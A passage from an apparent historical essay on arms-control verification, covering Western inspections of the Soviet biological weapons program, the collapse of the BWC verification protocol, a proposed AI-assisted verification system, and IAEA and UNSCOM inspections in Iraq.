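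Western leaders could have pushed harder, but they risked losing other benefits of the political opening that had made access possible. Gorbachev was accepting German reunification and the end of the Warsaw Pact while facing food shortages, independence movements and hard-line opponents who tried to overthrow him in August 1991. Kelly writes that the turmoil tended to moderate the pressure that Washington and London could apply, but that no investigation could have happened at all in earlier years.

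The United States and Britain dealt directly with the Soviet government instead of taking their evidence to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. In 1990 Gorbachev invited them to visit Biopreparat facilities.

### What the hosts hid in January 1991

Before the visits, the two sides negotiated which sites the team would see, how long it would stay, how many people it would include and what they could record. The talks gave the Soviets time to clean the buildings and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 a team of at most 15 people, including interpreters and support staff, visited four institutes that Pasechnik knew well.

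At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the team out of the plague laboratories and some of the chambers for testing airborne germs. The two sides also argued over access to a chamber built for explosive tests. Kelly writes that the officials knew a closer look would reveal offensive work.

Technical staff at Koltsovo, in Siberia, said they were researching smallpox. Senior officials then contradicted them but could not explain why the virus was there. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said the test chambers were for agricultural projects and the milling machines ground salt.

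These cover stories depended heavily on dual-use equipment. A milling machine can grind salt, and a visitor who knew nothing else about the institute might have believed that this one did. The team already had Pasechnik's description of the work, so each implausible answer supported his account. The visitors could not study documents, and the two sides disagreed over taking samples. The team left convinced that the program was offensive, but it had no physical evidence that would settle the matter for everyone.

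The Soviet Union then asked for visits in return. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites, including Fort Detrick in Maryland and Pine Bluff in Arkansas, both part of the American program before Nixon ended it. The team saw derelict storage bunkers, old fermenters and disused lines for filling weapons, and claimed that the United States was keeping a germ weapons capability in reserve. Kelly regards the claim as an attempt to match the Western accusations. But the ruins alone could not disprove it, because an opponent can see reserve capacity in facilities that their owner considers abandoned.

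Kanatjan Alibekov, a member of the Soviet team and a deputy director of Biopreparat, became the second major source on the program after he emigrated to the United States in 1992. Alibekov, who later called himself Ken Alibek, knew about more of the organization than Pasechnik did. He had also been on the Soviet side during the January visits, and he confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the inspectors before and during them. Most people first learned the story from his 1999 memoir.

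### Yeltsin's admission

Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region at the time of the outbreak. In May 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". Under American pressure he also acknowledged publicly that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program and that the program had continued until March 1992. He promised Bush and the British prime minister that he would abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge.

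According to Leitenberg, Yeltsin apparently thought that a decree would be enough, but the officers kept their posts. More defectors reported that work was continuing, and in August 1992 the American and British governments protested again. Although Yeltsin had admitted the violation, the two governments still could not establish whether it had stopped.

### The Trilateral Agreement

The next attempt was the Trilateral Agreement, a joint statement by the United States, Britain and Russia dated September 14, 1992. It announced that Russia had ended offensive research and dismantled its production lines. Russia agreed to accept visits to any non-military biological site at any time, subject to protecting commercial secrets, and to provide information about what it had dismantled. Accounts differ on what Russia promised about military sites. Leitenberg says the agreement committed Russia to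 open the Defense Ministry's laboratories, while Kelly's summary describes an unrestricted right to visit only for non-military sites.

Under the agreement, senior Russian academics first investigated Pasechnik's old institute, with Americans and Britons invited to observe. Kelly recalls that the foreign observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The inquiry found nothing wrong, but the observers were frustrated by how superficial it was and by the work still going on at the institute.

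American and British teams visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994, including Obolensk for the second time. At the other three, several organizations shared the same location or had close ties to a neighboring institute. Russia defined a site by its legal ownership, so inspectors had to stop at an organization's boundary even if the suspicious building was next door, unless they gave up a visit elsewhere to see it. They still found production halls hardened against attack, chambers for testing airborne germs and space for weapons-filling lines. The visits confirmed the charge that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty after 1975, but Kelly says they did not produce a "smoking gun".

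Later rules limited each visit to two days and required both sides to agree on its objectives. At a meeting in 1994, the Americans and British gave Russia a confidential history of their own former weapons programs. Russia did not give its own account until October, and it disappointed them. Russia never let them into its military laboratories. This left a large gap, because Kelly thought the core of the program was military and Biopreparat was only the outer part.

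#### The Russian visits to Pfizer

Russia also used its right to visit sites in the other two countries. In February 1994 its inspectors visited two American plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. One, at Vigo, Indiana, had been a germ weapons plant at the end of the Second World War and was plainly a ruin from that period. The other, in Connecticut, was a working Pfizer site.

Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that it agreed to the visits only after Vice President Al Gore personally intervened. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to have compromised anything valuable. But they alarmed the whole American drug industry, and he names its hostility as one reason the United States later rejected inspections under the convention. A British company, Evans Medical, received a similar visit the next month. With government advisers present, it had little difficulty showing the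 Russians that it was not making weapons.

#### How the process ended

The three governments last met in October 1995. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, who did not reply.

Leitenberg holds Russia responsible because its negotiators obstructed the talks until they failed and Yeltsin lost interest. Kelly agrees that Russia did not cooperate, but he also blames a lack of collective resolve. Washington had other business with Moscow that seemed more likely to succeed, and it was hard to keep senior politicians interested. The two explanations are compatible, since Russia had little to lose by refusing to cooperate and the other two governments never imposed serious consequences when it did. Iklé had described this weakness in 1961.

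Paying former weapons institutes to do civilian work gave outsiders more access than the agreement had. Leitenberg reports that American and European conversion programs let outsiders into the former Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry facilities and provided assurance that the facilities' later work was legitimate. Kelly was less satisfied, because many of the directors who had run the illegal work were still in charge and the programs revealed little about the past. The programs also did not give outsiders access to the military laboratories.

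### The attempt to add inspections

Meanwhile, government experts from the convention's member countries studied 21 possible measures for checking compliance with the treaty and reported in 1993. Negotiations on a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty, began in 1995. The discovery of the Soviet and Iraqi programs helped motivate the negotiations, according to Yang Ruifu in *Biological Inspections in Iraq*.

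After six years the negotiators had a 343-page text, full of square brackets around disputed wording. In 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, produced a 218-page compromise. It would have required governments to declare certain biological facilities, and international staff would have made routine "transparency visits" to some of them. Members could also have asked for clarification of suspicious facts or an investigation of a suspected violation.

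On July 23 and 24, 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks supported finishing the protocol on the basis of Tóth's text. The next day the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said no amendment could save it. Other governments knew Washington disliked the draft, but few expected it to reject the negotiation as well, according to *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002).

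#### The American objections

Mahley argued mainly from numbers in his statement, which the State Department's International Information Programs published in *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001). He compared biology with chemistry, where inspections already worked. The ingredients of chemical weapons have civilian uses, but relatively few plants make them, and those plants are recognizable because the chemicals are so toxic and corrosive. Governments can declare all of these plants, inspectors can visit them regularly, and any undeclared plant that is found is immediately suspicious.

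Almost any sizable biological laboratory, by contrast, could do some weapons work. Mahley said that the United States alone had thousands and perhaps tens of thousands of relevant facilities, which opened, closed and moved too often for any list to stay accurate. The protocol would have covered only some of them, and inspectors would have visited only some of the facilities it covered. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has 10,000 relevant laboratories, declares 500 and receives five routine visits a year. A weapons laboratory placed at random among the 10,000 would have a one in 2,000 chance of a visit that year. But a cheating government would put the work in an undeclared laboratory, which would receive no routine visits.

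He also thought visits would cause harm. Inspectors might learn commercial secrets just by looking around a drug plant, because its layout can reveal its methods and its capacity can reveal its market. Visits to defensive laboratories might expose weaknesses in American protection against germ attack. Companies that hid things for legitimate reasons might attract false accusations. Since open countries have the most biotechnology, most visits would take place in the countries least likely to be making weapons.

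Mahley said the United States had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and found that even those would not yield "useful, accurate, or complete information". If he was right, a stronger protocol would not have helped.

In November 2001 John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms-control official, added the political objection that a country could join the protocol, declare its innocent laboratories and keep its secret ones. He argued that membership would then give that country a "safe harbor" and give everyone else false confidence.

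#### The replies

Pearson, Dando and Sims, British academics who had followed the negotiations closely and supported the protocol, answered Bolton point by point in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (2002). They observed that no government could be expected to declare an illegal weapons program under any treaty. In their view, declarations were useful because other members could check them. If a country's declaration left out a laboratory that other members knew about, or did not match what they saw, they could demand an explanation. Because this would make exposure more likely, Pearson, Dando and Sims expected cheats to stay out of the protocol.

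They also pointed out that the United States had not used the procedures it already had. Bolton named several governments he accused of breaking the convention, but did not answer when a journalist asked whether the United States would call a formal meeting of the members about those governments. Cuba had called such a meeting in 1997 over an accusation against the United States. James Leonard, a former American ambassador, conceded to Congress in July 2001 that the draft was imperfect but argued that completing it would still make the United States safer, according to a summary of his testimony by International Information Programs.

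The experience in Russia partly supports both sides. It supports Mahley's doubts about routine visits. The inspectors at Obolensk and Leningrad knew where to go and what to ask only because Pasechnik had told them, and without his help they would have seen test chambers and been told the work was agricultural. But the visits were still worth making because they confirmed a defector's account, which satellites could not do, and forced officials to give explanations that other evidence could contradict. The protocol's procedures for investigating suspicions would have allowed such visits, and Mahley's argument about random sampling does not apply to them.

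Mahley's demand for complete information was also stricter than the standard that American governments had applied to Soviet missiles, which was to catch militarily significant violations early enough to respond. The protocol's supporters could reasonably argue that a measure could be useful without meeting Mahley's standard. They found it harder to answer the possibility that cheats would not join. A refusal to join might draw attention to a country, but it would prove nothing, and many innocent countries might also stay out.

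The talks might have failed even without the American rejection, because several governments were demanding concessions that others would not make. In his July statement, Mahley quoted one delegation that wanted to dissolve the separate export controls that suppliers use to restrict sales of sensitive technology. Washington and its allies considered those controls essential.

#### The end of the negotiations

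The members met again in Geneva in November 2001, weeks after letters containing anthrax had killed people in the United States. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) reports that on the final day, diplomats had nearly finished a joint declaration when, less than two hours before the scheduled close, the American delegation proposed annual meetings on the condition that the members end the protocol group's mandate. Tóth thought the declaration was "95 percent ready". The conference suspended its work for a year without adopting the declaration.

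Rissanen saw a contradiction in the American position, because each accusation that another country was cheating strengthened the case for an accepted way to test such accusations. American conduct was also in question after the *New York Times* reported in September 2001 on secret American biodefense research that came close to the treaty's limits. Diplomats told Rissanen that the United States had left this work out of its annual reports to other members. With no way to inspect it, other countries had to accept an American assurance that the work was defensive, much as the United States had once had to accept Soviet assurances.

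From 2003 the members held yearly discussions on subjects such as disease surveillance and codes of conduct for scientists, but they did not resume negotiations on the protocol.

### The convention in 2026

The laboratories at the center of the old dispute remained closed for decades. In 2014 Leitenberg reported that outsiders still could not visit the Russian Defense Ministry's three main biological laboratories or know whether they were doing offensive work. In 2016 Zilinskas described the military institutes as closed, along with Russia's plague-control institutes.

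Both men were also troubled by a February 2012 article in which Vladimir Putin listed "genetic" weapons among those based on new physical principles that he wanted Russia to develop. The convention would forbid such weapons. Leitenberg noted in 2014 that Putin had neither withdrawn nor clarified the remark, and Zilinskas thought that it might point to a new generation of the old program. But a phrase in an article is weak evidence of a program, and Russia might keep laboratories closed either to hide a violation or out of ordinary military secrecy.

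American findings have become firmer. In April 2002 the Bush administration declined to certify that Russia was complying with the convention. In later annual compliance reports, the State Department raised only questions and concerns, but since 2021 it has stated that Russia has an offensive program and is violating the convention. The public versions contain little of the evidence, so other governments can't judge its strength for themselves.

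#### The working group

In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with compliance and verification among its seven subjects. The group held its ninth and next-to-last session in August 2026, leaving five days of negotiation to finish its report. The members will consider its recommendations at a review conference in 2027.

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the August session made progress on a body to review developments in science and technology. Delegates remained divided over export controls, as they had been in 2001. On verification, the group's December 2025 drafts recommended only creating another working group.

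The convention's main source of regular information is a voluntary report that members can submit each year on their relevant laboratories and activities. The convention's support unit received 113 of these reports in the year covered by its 2025 annual report. Seventy-four governments did not let the public read theirs.

#### The proposal for AI-assisted verification

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He gave few details. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* suggests what such a system could do without any change to the treaty.

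The paper mainly suggests analyzing documents without visiting anyone. Software could translate the annual reports and compare them with scientific papers, patents, budgets and purchasing notices. It might detect that a laboratory had suddenly stopped publishing in its usual field, or had begun to buy equipment for more dangerous germs. A human analyst would check the finding, and a government could then use it to ask questions under the convention's consultation article. The paper proposes a voluntary one-year trial.

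This could make monitoring cheaper and help governments with few analysts. But the system would know most about countries that publish a lot, so it might raise more questions about open countries than about secretive ones. If it were limited to public information, it would miss most of the annual reports, and someone could feed it false documents. Governments would also have to agree on who ran it, and many would distrust one run by the United States or by a single company.

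Software would have had difficulty detecting the Soviet program, which was hidden inside a real civilian industry. It might have flagged an oddity in the published record, such as a large institute with few papers, and given analysts a reason to look closer, but it could not have shown what was in the test chambers at Obolensk. A better warning also would not have removed the obstacles that the Americans and British faced after 1989, when they had good evidence and the Russian military still refused to let them in.

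### Whether the unverified ban did harm

Critics of the convention argue that it was worse than no treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* lists it among agreements that either failed to deliver or left the United States complacent and its adversaries bolder. The Soviet case gives this argument some force, because Moscow got credit for renouncing germ weapons while it expanded its program. Kelly notes that after Sverdlovsk, Western governments were alert to the danger but did not organize a common response.

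But the damage is hard to trace to the treaty. Nixon had given up American germ weapons before the treaty existed, and the Soviet program began long before it. Without the treaty, the United States would have had no better view into Soviet laboratories, and Soviet officers would still have wanted to catch up with Western biology. The treaty may have made Western officials slower to believe the worst, but the sources that make this charge do not show that officials ignored a particular warning because of it.

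Defenders say the ban set a norm, a shared standard that governments feel some pressure to meet or at least appear to meet. Events after 1989 offer evidence for this. Because the Soviet Union had signed the convention, Pasechnik was describing a violation, and the United States and Britain could demand that it stop. Gorbachev denied the program rather than defending it as a legitimate deterrent. Kelly thinks the investigation also influenced Yeltsin's decision to give up the right to retaliate in kind against a germ attack, a right the Soviet Union had reserved when it joined the Geneva Protocol.

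The American officials who rejected the protocol still relied on the norm. On the day he announced the rejection, Mahley told reporters that the treaty's prohibitions still bound all 143 members, International Information Programs reported. Pearson and colleagues found the American position inconsistent because the United States supported a convention with hardly any means of checking compliance but rejected a protocol for having inadequate ones.

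A norm can also weaken if countries see others break it without consequences. The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2002) warned that the hostile use of biological or chemical agents, especially by a major state, might erode it altogether. The Soviet violation was a secret buildup, and its exposure did not have that effect. Treaty membership grew from 143 in 2001 to 155 a few years later, after Biopreparat had become widely known. That is encouraging, but joining required little of a government when nobody could inspect its laboratories, and we can't tell from the count how many members would have built weapons without the ban.

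## Iraq's nuclear program beside inspected sites, 1981 to 1997

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the NPT had inspectors, but Iraq still spent most of a decade working toward a nuclear weapon without their finding out. Iraq joined the treaty in 1969 and agreed to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA. The agency's inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad twice a year to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage building. These facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), whose author led one of the inspections after the Gulf War.

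### The program after Osirak

In 1976 France sold Iraq a large research reactor called Osirak. Israel bombed it in June 1981, just before it was due to start, because the Israeli government believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for weapons. Iraq denied any such plan.

Albright (1997), who took part in the later inspections, reports in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* that Iraqi leaders then decided to keep further weapons work completely secret and outside safeguards. In late 1981 they set up an office to enrich uranium, which means raising the proportion of the isotope that a bomb needs. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who ran the program, told inspectors that it could not have gone ahead without the Israeli attack on Osirak. He may have been exaggerating, since Iraqi scientists were already studying enrichment before the raid. Even so, the secret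 program replaced a reactor that would have been under safeguards.

Iraq tried at least five enrichment methods and spent more than $1 billion on them. In 1988 it formally decided to build nuclear weapons and planned to have the first by the summer of 1991.

Much of the early work took place at Tuwaitha itself. Dimitri Perricos led the first team to inspect the site after the war. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, quotes him as saying the team found a whole area "where safeguards inspectors had never been before".

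Iraq also disguised its main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Tucker (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, explains that the plant had no security fence, because it stood inside a larger military zone, and no visible power supply, because the cable ran underground. American analysts therefore had little reason to think it important. Iraqi officials knew roughly what American satellites could see, because the United States had shared satellite pictures with them during the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s.

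### What the inspectors could conclude

Outsiders often took the inspectors' reports to mean that Iraq was not building a bomb. In *Disarming Iraq*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Phillips (2002) complains that the agency gave Iraq a clean bill of health before the war, but the agency had verified only the nuclear material Iraq had declared.

By O'Neill's formula, such a report was little evidence about secret work. If a secret weapons program would use none of a country's declared material, inspectors will find that material in place whether or not the program exists. *h* and *f* are then equal, and the formula returns the analyst's original estimate, *p*. Someone who had put the chance of a secret Iraqi program at 30 per cent should have left it there after every successful visit.

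After the Security Council's inspections of Iraq stopped in December 1998, the IAEA continued to check sealed stocks of uranium there under its ordinary safeguards agreement with Iraq, and Iraq cooperated. According to the IAEA, its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said these checks were no substitute for the Council's inspections and could not provide the assurance the Council wanted.

Iraq evaded safeguards even at declared facilities. It secretly irradiated material in one of the inspected reactors and extracted about five grams of plutonium, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists' digest of IAEA reports. That was far too little for a weapon, but Iraq was learning how to produce plutonium.

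The agency's caution was also partly to blame. Under its agreements, it could demand a "special inspection" of an undeclared site. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, writes that the agency gave up this right in practice by hardly ever using it, because a demand could cause a diplomatic crisis. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who became a deputy leader of the agency's Iraq team, names only two exceptions, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993.

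The IAEA also lacked information that others had. Western intelligence services had tracked Iraq's purchases for centrifuges, one of the enrichment methods, and European newspapers had reported on them. American forces bombed a fertilizer plant at Al Qaim on the third night of the 1991 air campaign because they knew, as the IAEA did not, that it was producing uranium concentrate.

Safeguards probably still made it harder for Iraq to get a bomb. Iraq already had highly enriched uranium in its reactor fuel, but the agency was counting it. Iraq instead spent years trying to enrich uranium itself. It ordered the fuel diverted only in August 1990, after it had invaded Kuwait and war was likely.

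### Resolution 687

A US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991. On April 3, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the terms of a formal ceasefire, which Iraq accepted three days later. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometers, and all nuclear weapons work. It had 15 days to declare what it held and where.

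The resolution divided the inspections between two bodies. A new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, would handle chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The IAEA would handle nuclear work and take custody of any material usable in a weapon, but UNSCOM had the power to choose undeclared nuclear sites for the IAEA to inspect. The two bodies needed each other, and Kelley recalls frequent friction between them.

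An exchange of letters completed on May 14 spelled out the inspectors' rights. The inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, demand documents, interview people and take samples, and Iraq could not refuse. No country would have accepted such terms in an ordinary treaty.

Iraq also faced a penalty before anyone had proved a violation, because the ban on its exports, including oil, was to last until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. This partly answered Iklé's question about what happens after detection. But the drafters expected quick results, and gave the IAEA 45 days to plan the removal or destruction of Iraq's nuclear assets and another 45, once the Council approved the plan, to carry it out.

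### The discoveries of 1991

In its first declaration, on April 18, Iraq denied having any nuclear material usable in weapons. Its second, on April 27, listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and the plant at Al Qaim but left out the enrichment plants and the weapons development site at Al Atheer.

The IAEA's first team, with 35 members, arrived in mid-May. Bombs had wrecked Tuwaitha, but the Iraqis had moved the most sensitive reactor fuel during the air campaign and buried it in farmland. They readily showed the inspectors where it was, but were much less helpful about everything else. Someone had stripped the suspicious buildings of equipment, damaged some further after the bombing, and scattered debris from elsewhere to hide traces of earlier work. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed a far larger electricity supply than such a factory would need.

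#### The defector and the trucks

As soon as the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha and taking them away. American analysts could not identify the discs until a human source explained that they were magnets for electromagnetic enrichment, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and later abandoned. Veterans of the American wartime program also studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya.

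David Kay, who led the second inspection, said the first Iraqi to defect after the war had described the method. The defector had faked his death on the road to Mosul, but a journalist revealed within two months that he was alive. Kay said the Iraqi authorities then killed the defector's family, "down to second cousins". Phillips quotes this account, which rests on Kay's word.

The second team began work on June 22. It tried to enter a military camp at Abu Ghraib, where the Iraqis had taken the equipment, but guards turned the inspectors away. The guards let them in three days later, but by then the equipment was gone. American satellites tracked the trucks carrying it to another camp, at Fallujah, and on June 28 the team arrived at the gate without warning.

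While the guards argued, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Two others followed it onto a highway and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, many with their loads only partly covered. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots over the inspectors' heads. The Security Council protested, and on July 7 Iraq admitted to three enrichment programs. It also disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA, but insisted that it had complied with the NPT.

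The evidence came from several sources, none of which would have been enough alone. Satellites had photographed the magnets, but they could not be identified from the images. The defector could explain the method but could not prove to other governments that Iraq was using it. The inspectors got that proof only because someone told them where to go.

#### The parking lot

Iraq still denied having designed a weapon. In September, the sixth team acted on American intelligence and searched two buildings in central Baghdad where the program had kept its records. Kelley writes that about 90% of the inspectors on these searches were American.

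On September 23 Iraqi officials took back most of the papers from the first building and kept them for about six hours. Iraq later said that its officials had removed the documents on weapons design during that time. The inspectors had already secured some important documents. The next day the inspectors seized more papers at the second building, and guards would not let them take the papers out of the parking lot. The inspectors refused to hand them over and stayed there for four days, while television broadcast the standoff, until Iraq gave way.

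One of the captured documents was a progress report on the design of a bomb. Others included payrolls and organization charts, which showed a large and well-funded program. On October 14 Iraq admitted that it had studied how to make a weapon, and a week later it admitted that it had built Al Atheer partly for that work.

Most of the destruction of Iraq's nuclear equipment was over by late 1992. The inspectors worked quickly because they feared the Council might end their mission. Kelley regrets that they blew up buildings and broke up centrifuge parts before studying them properly. When they later asked about the equipment, Iraqi officials sometimes answered that the inspectors should know what they had destroyed.

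### How close Iraq was to a weapon

Estimates of Iraq's progress depend on which route to a bomb they consider. Albright's account gives several dates:

| Route or goal | Likely timing |
|---|---|
| Iraq's 1988 plan | First weapon by summer 1991 |
| Electromagnetic enrichment at Tarmiya | First planned batch of weapon-grade uranium in 1992 at the earliest, perhaps 1993 or later |
| Centrifuge enrichment | A working plant a few years after the Gulf War |
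| "Crash program" using safeguarded reactor fuel | Planned for about February 1991; probably summer or the end of 1991 in practice |
| Warhead for a ballistic missile | Significantly later than the first device |

Inspectors learned of the crash program only in August 1995, after the defection of Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had supervised the weapons work. Until then, a reasonable estimate of when Iraq could build a bomb had to start from its own enrichment plants, which were behind schedule. The crash program was meant to save time by using reactor fuel, but it was already several months late when bombing stopped the work in January 1991. Even a 1991 date for a finished bomb assumes that Iraq's engineers would have solved their remaining problems.

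The IAEA found no sign that Iraq had completed a weapon or produced more than a few grams of weapons-usable material. According to a summary of its findings published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, Iraq had made major progress on a weapon but still faced "significant hurdles". Britain's official Iraq Inquiry later noted that the agency had also accounted for all the fuel Iraq had meant to divert.

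Still, the crash program showed that inspections of declared material could detect a violation too late. Inspectors would certainly have noticed the missing fuel at their next visit, but they came only twice a year. If Iraq had removed the fuel just after a visit, it would have had about six months before the next one, which was as long as it had allowed for building the bomb.

### Changing the safeguards

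After 1991 the IAEA set out to look for undeclared nuclear work as well as check declared material, in a reform known as Programme 93+2. The agency already had the power to make some of the changes, but others required governments to accept new obligations.

#### Environmental sampling

Nuclear work leaves tiny traces on surfaces and in air, soil and water. Inspectors can sample these to detect work that a government has not admitted, even after it has removed the equipment. In Iraq, samples from waterways helped show that the country was not secretly producing plutonium.

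Sampling can also raise false alarms. Some samples from Iraq picked up contamination in the IAEA's own facilities, which led to false accusations against Iraq. The agency later introduced much stricter handling. Sampling works only if inspectors can get close enough to a site, and it cannot reveal weapons work that involves no nuclear material, such as calculations or tests of ordinary explosives.

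#### Outside intelligence

Governments gave inspectors in Iraq briefings, drawings made from satellite images, and photographs from an American U-2 aircraft flying for the UN. These showed the inspectors where to look, which their old procedures could not do.

But intelligence services missed things too. They did not know about one centrifuge plant, Al Furat, until Iraq accidentally declared it. Some tips produced no evidence. An American dam expert checked rumors that a dam near Mosul hid nuclear construction and found nothing suspicious, and French military divers searched the Tigris for the cooling intakes of a reactor that turned out not to exist. The agency also depends on what governments choose to share, and a government may have its own reasons for accusing another.

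#### The Additional Protocol

In May 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement countries can add to their existing safeguards. In the IAEA's *Statement To The Fifty-second Session Of The United Nations General Assembly*, the agency's director general, Hans Blix, said it would give inspections "added teeth".

A country that accepts the protocol must report its uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment and every building on a nuclear site, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can visit places on such a site at short notice and ask to take environmental samples elsewhere. Under these rules, Iraq would have had to describe all of Tuwaitha, and inspectors could have asked to see the part they had never entered. Leaving a building off the list would have been a violation. A plant like Tarmiya, far from any declared site, would still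 have been hard to find without a tip.

The protocol is voluntary, and it gives inspectors far weaker rights than Resolution 687 did. Even under the protocol, the agency can take years to conclude that a country has no undeclared nuclear material. South Africa gave up its bombs before it invited inspectors in and cooperated with them from 1993, but the agency did not reach that conclusion until 2010. At the end of 2020, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, 131 countries applied both the protocol and full safeguards. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 72 of them. In the other 59, it could conclude this only for declared material.

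A favorable conclusion can also be wrong. Kelley writes that the IAEA had concluded by 2012 that Iraq had no undeclared nuclear material, but in 2014 several kilograms of unreported uranium compounds were found in Mosul. The compounds did not indicate a new weapons program. Iraq reported the find to the UN secretary-general instead of the IAEA.

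## Iraq's concealment from UN inspectors, 1991 to 1998

While the IAEA uncovered Iraq's nuclear program, UNSCOM looked for chemical weapons, biological weapons and long-range missiles. The exchange of letters of May 1991 gave UNSCOM the same sweeping rights of access as the IAEA, and its first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, could use aircraft, laboratories and intelligence from several governments. Iraq still hid almost all of its biological weapons program from UNSCOM for four years.

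UNSCOM later reconstructed Iraq's decision to cheat in its closing report, circulated as *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). In the spring of 1991, a committee of senior officials, including Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz, chose to give up only part of what the Security Council had banned. Iraq would hand over mainly its older weapons, keep the equipment and documents it needed to resume production, and deny ever having had an offensive biological program. It also held back two-thirds of its working long-range missiles.

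The committee's instructions to the nuclear weapons site at Al Atheer on hiding its work are dated April 4, 1991, the day after the Council passed the resolution. Inspectors did not find the document until 1995, according to an UNSCOM briefing reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008).

### Declarations, dispersal and advance warning

Under the Council's plan, Iraq would declare everything it had, UNSCOM would check the declarations, and the banned items would then be destroyed under supervision. Iraq declared as little as it could. When inspectors proved that a declaration had left something out, Iraqi officials admitted only that item and called the new declaration complete. Tucker, who served as an UNSCOM inspector, calls this pattern "cheat and retreat".

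Iraqi officials tried to work out how much the inspectors knew and wrote their declarations to match. As a result, agreement between a declaration and UNSCOM's information was poor evidence that either was complete. The inspectors eventually stopped revealing everything they knew.

Between May 1992 and September 1997, Iraq submitted five supposedly full and final accounts of its biological work. The early versions described a small defensive research project with ten scientists. Tucker reports that the inspectors noticed a gap between the top officials and the technicians, where a real organization would have had middle managers. UNSCOM eventually counted more than 150 scientists and senior technicians in the program.

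Before the inspectors arrived in 1991, Iraq also removed 197 pieces of banned glass equipment from its main chemical weapons plant. Officials packed them into shipping containers and moved them repeatedly between sites in Baghdad until 1996. Inspectors' right to enter any building is of limited use if the evidence can be moved to another building before they arrive.

Iraqi intelligence tried to learn where the inspectors were going by bugging their hotel rooms and offices, tapping their telephones and infiltrating UNSCOM's Baghdad staff. The inspectors could reach distant sites quickly only by helicopter, and Iraq insisted on 15 hours' notice of flights, supposedly so that its air defenses would not shoot the helicopter down. The inspectors would name a large block of airspace to disguise their destination, but this still gave the Iraqis a clue.

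When other methods of concealment failed, Iraqi officials kept the inspectors out. In July 1992 UNSCOM asked to search the Agriculture Ministry for missile documents, and the Iraqis refused for 17 days, until the Security Council threatened military action.

After 1992, surprise searches of suspected sites repeatedly found nothing. Tucker attributes this partly to Iraqi spying, and inspectors sometimes arrived to find a building suspiciously clean. But a search could also find nothing because the tip was wrong or the weapons no longer existed. The inspectors often could not tell which explanation was right.

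### Cover stories for biological plants

Iraq built its main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, in the desert southwest of Baghdad in 1988. It used no foreign contractors and ordered the plant's equipment in the names of other organizations. This secrecy kept American and allied aircraft from bombing the plant in 1991. That May, Iraq itself put Al Hakam on a list of civilian biological sites, according to UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq*, a history by the UN body that later replaced UNSCOM.

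Iraq's cover story for the Al Hakam plant was that it would make single-cell protein, an animal feed grown from microbes. Before the first inspection, in September 1991, Iraqi staff cleaned the equipment, set up a fake laboratory and rehearsed answers to likely questions. They introduced an expert on single-cell protein as the director, and he later admitted he had not been working on any such project at the time. The plant did produce a little protein in later years, mostly collected from brewery waste.

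The inspectors were suspicious of Al Hakam because it had air defenses, bunkers and widely separated buildings, and made little economic sense as a feed factory. But an outside laboratory found no trace of biological agents in their samples, and the inspectors thought the plant's safety precautions were too poor for anyone to have handled dangerous germs there. Iraq had accepted risks to its workers that the inspectors, who knew Western practice, did not expect. They made only one limited visit in 1992 and another in 1993.

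A second plant, at Al Dawrah in the Baghdad suburbs, was even harder to recognize as a weapons site because its cover story was largely true. A foreign company had built it to make foot-and-mouth vaccine, and the plant did make vaccine until the weapons program took it over in 1990. The conversion required little more than a few new walls. Inspectors visited repeatedly from September 1991 and saw that the plant could produce biological agents, but concluded that it was legitimate. They did not sample its equipment extensively until after Iraq confessed.

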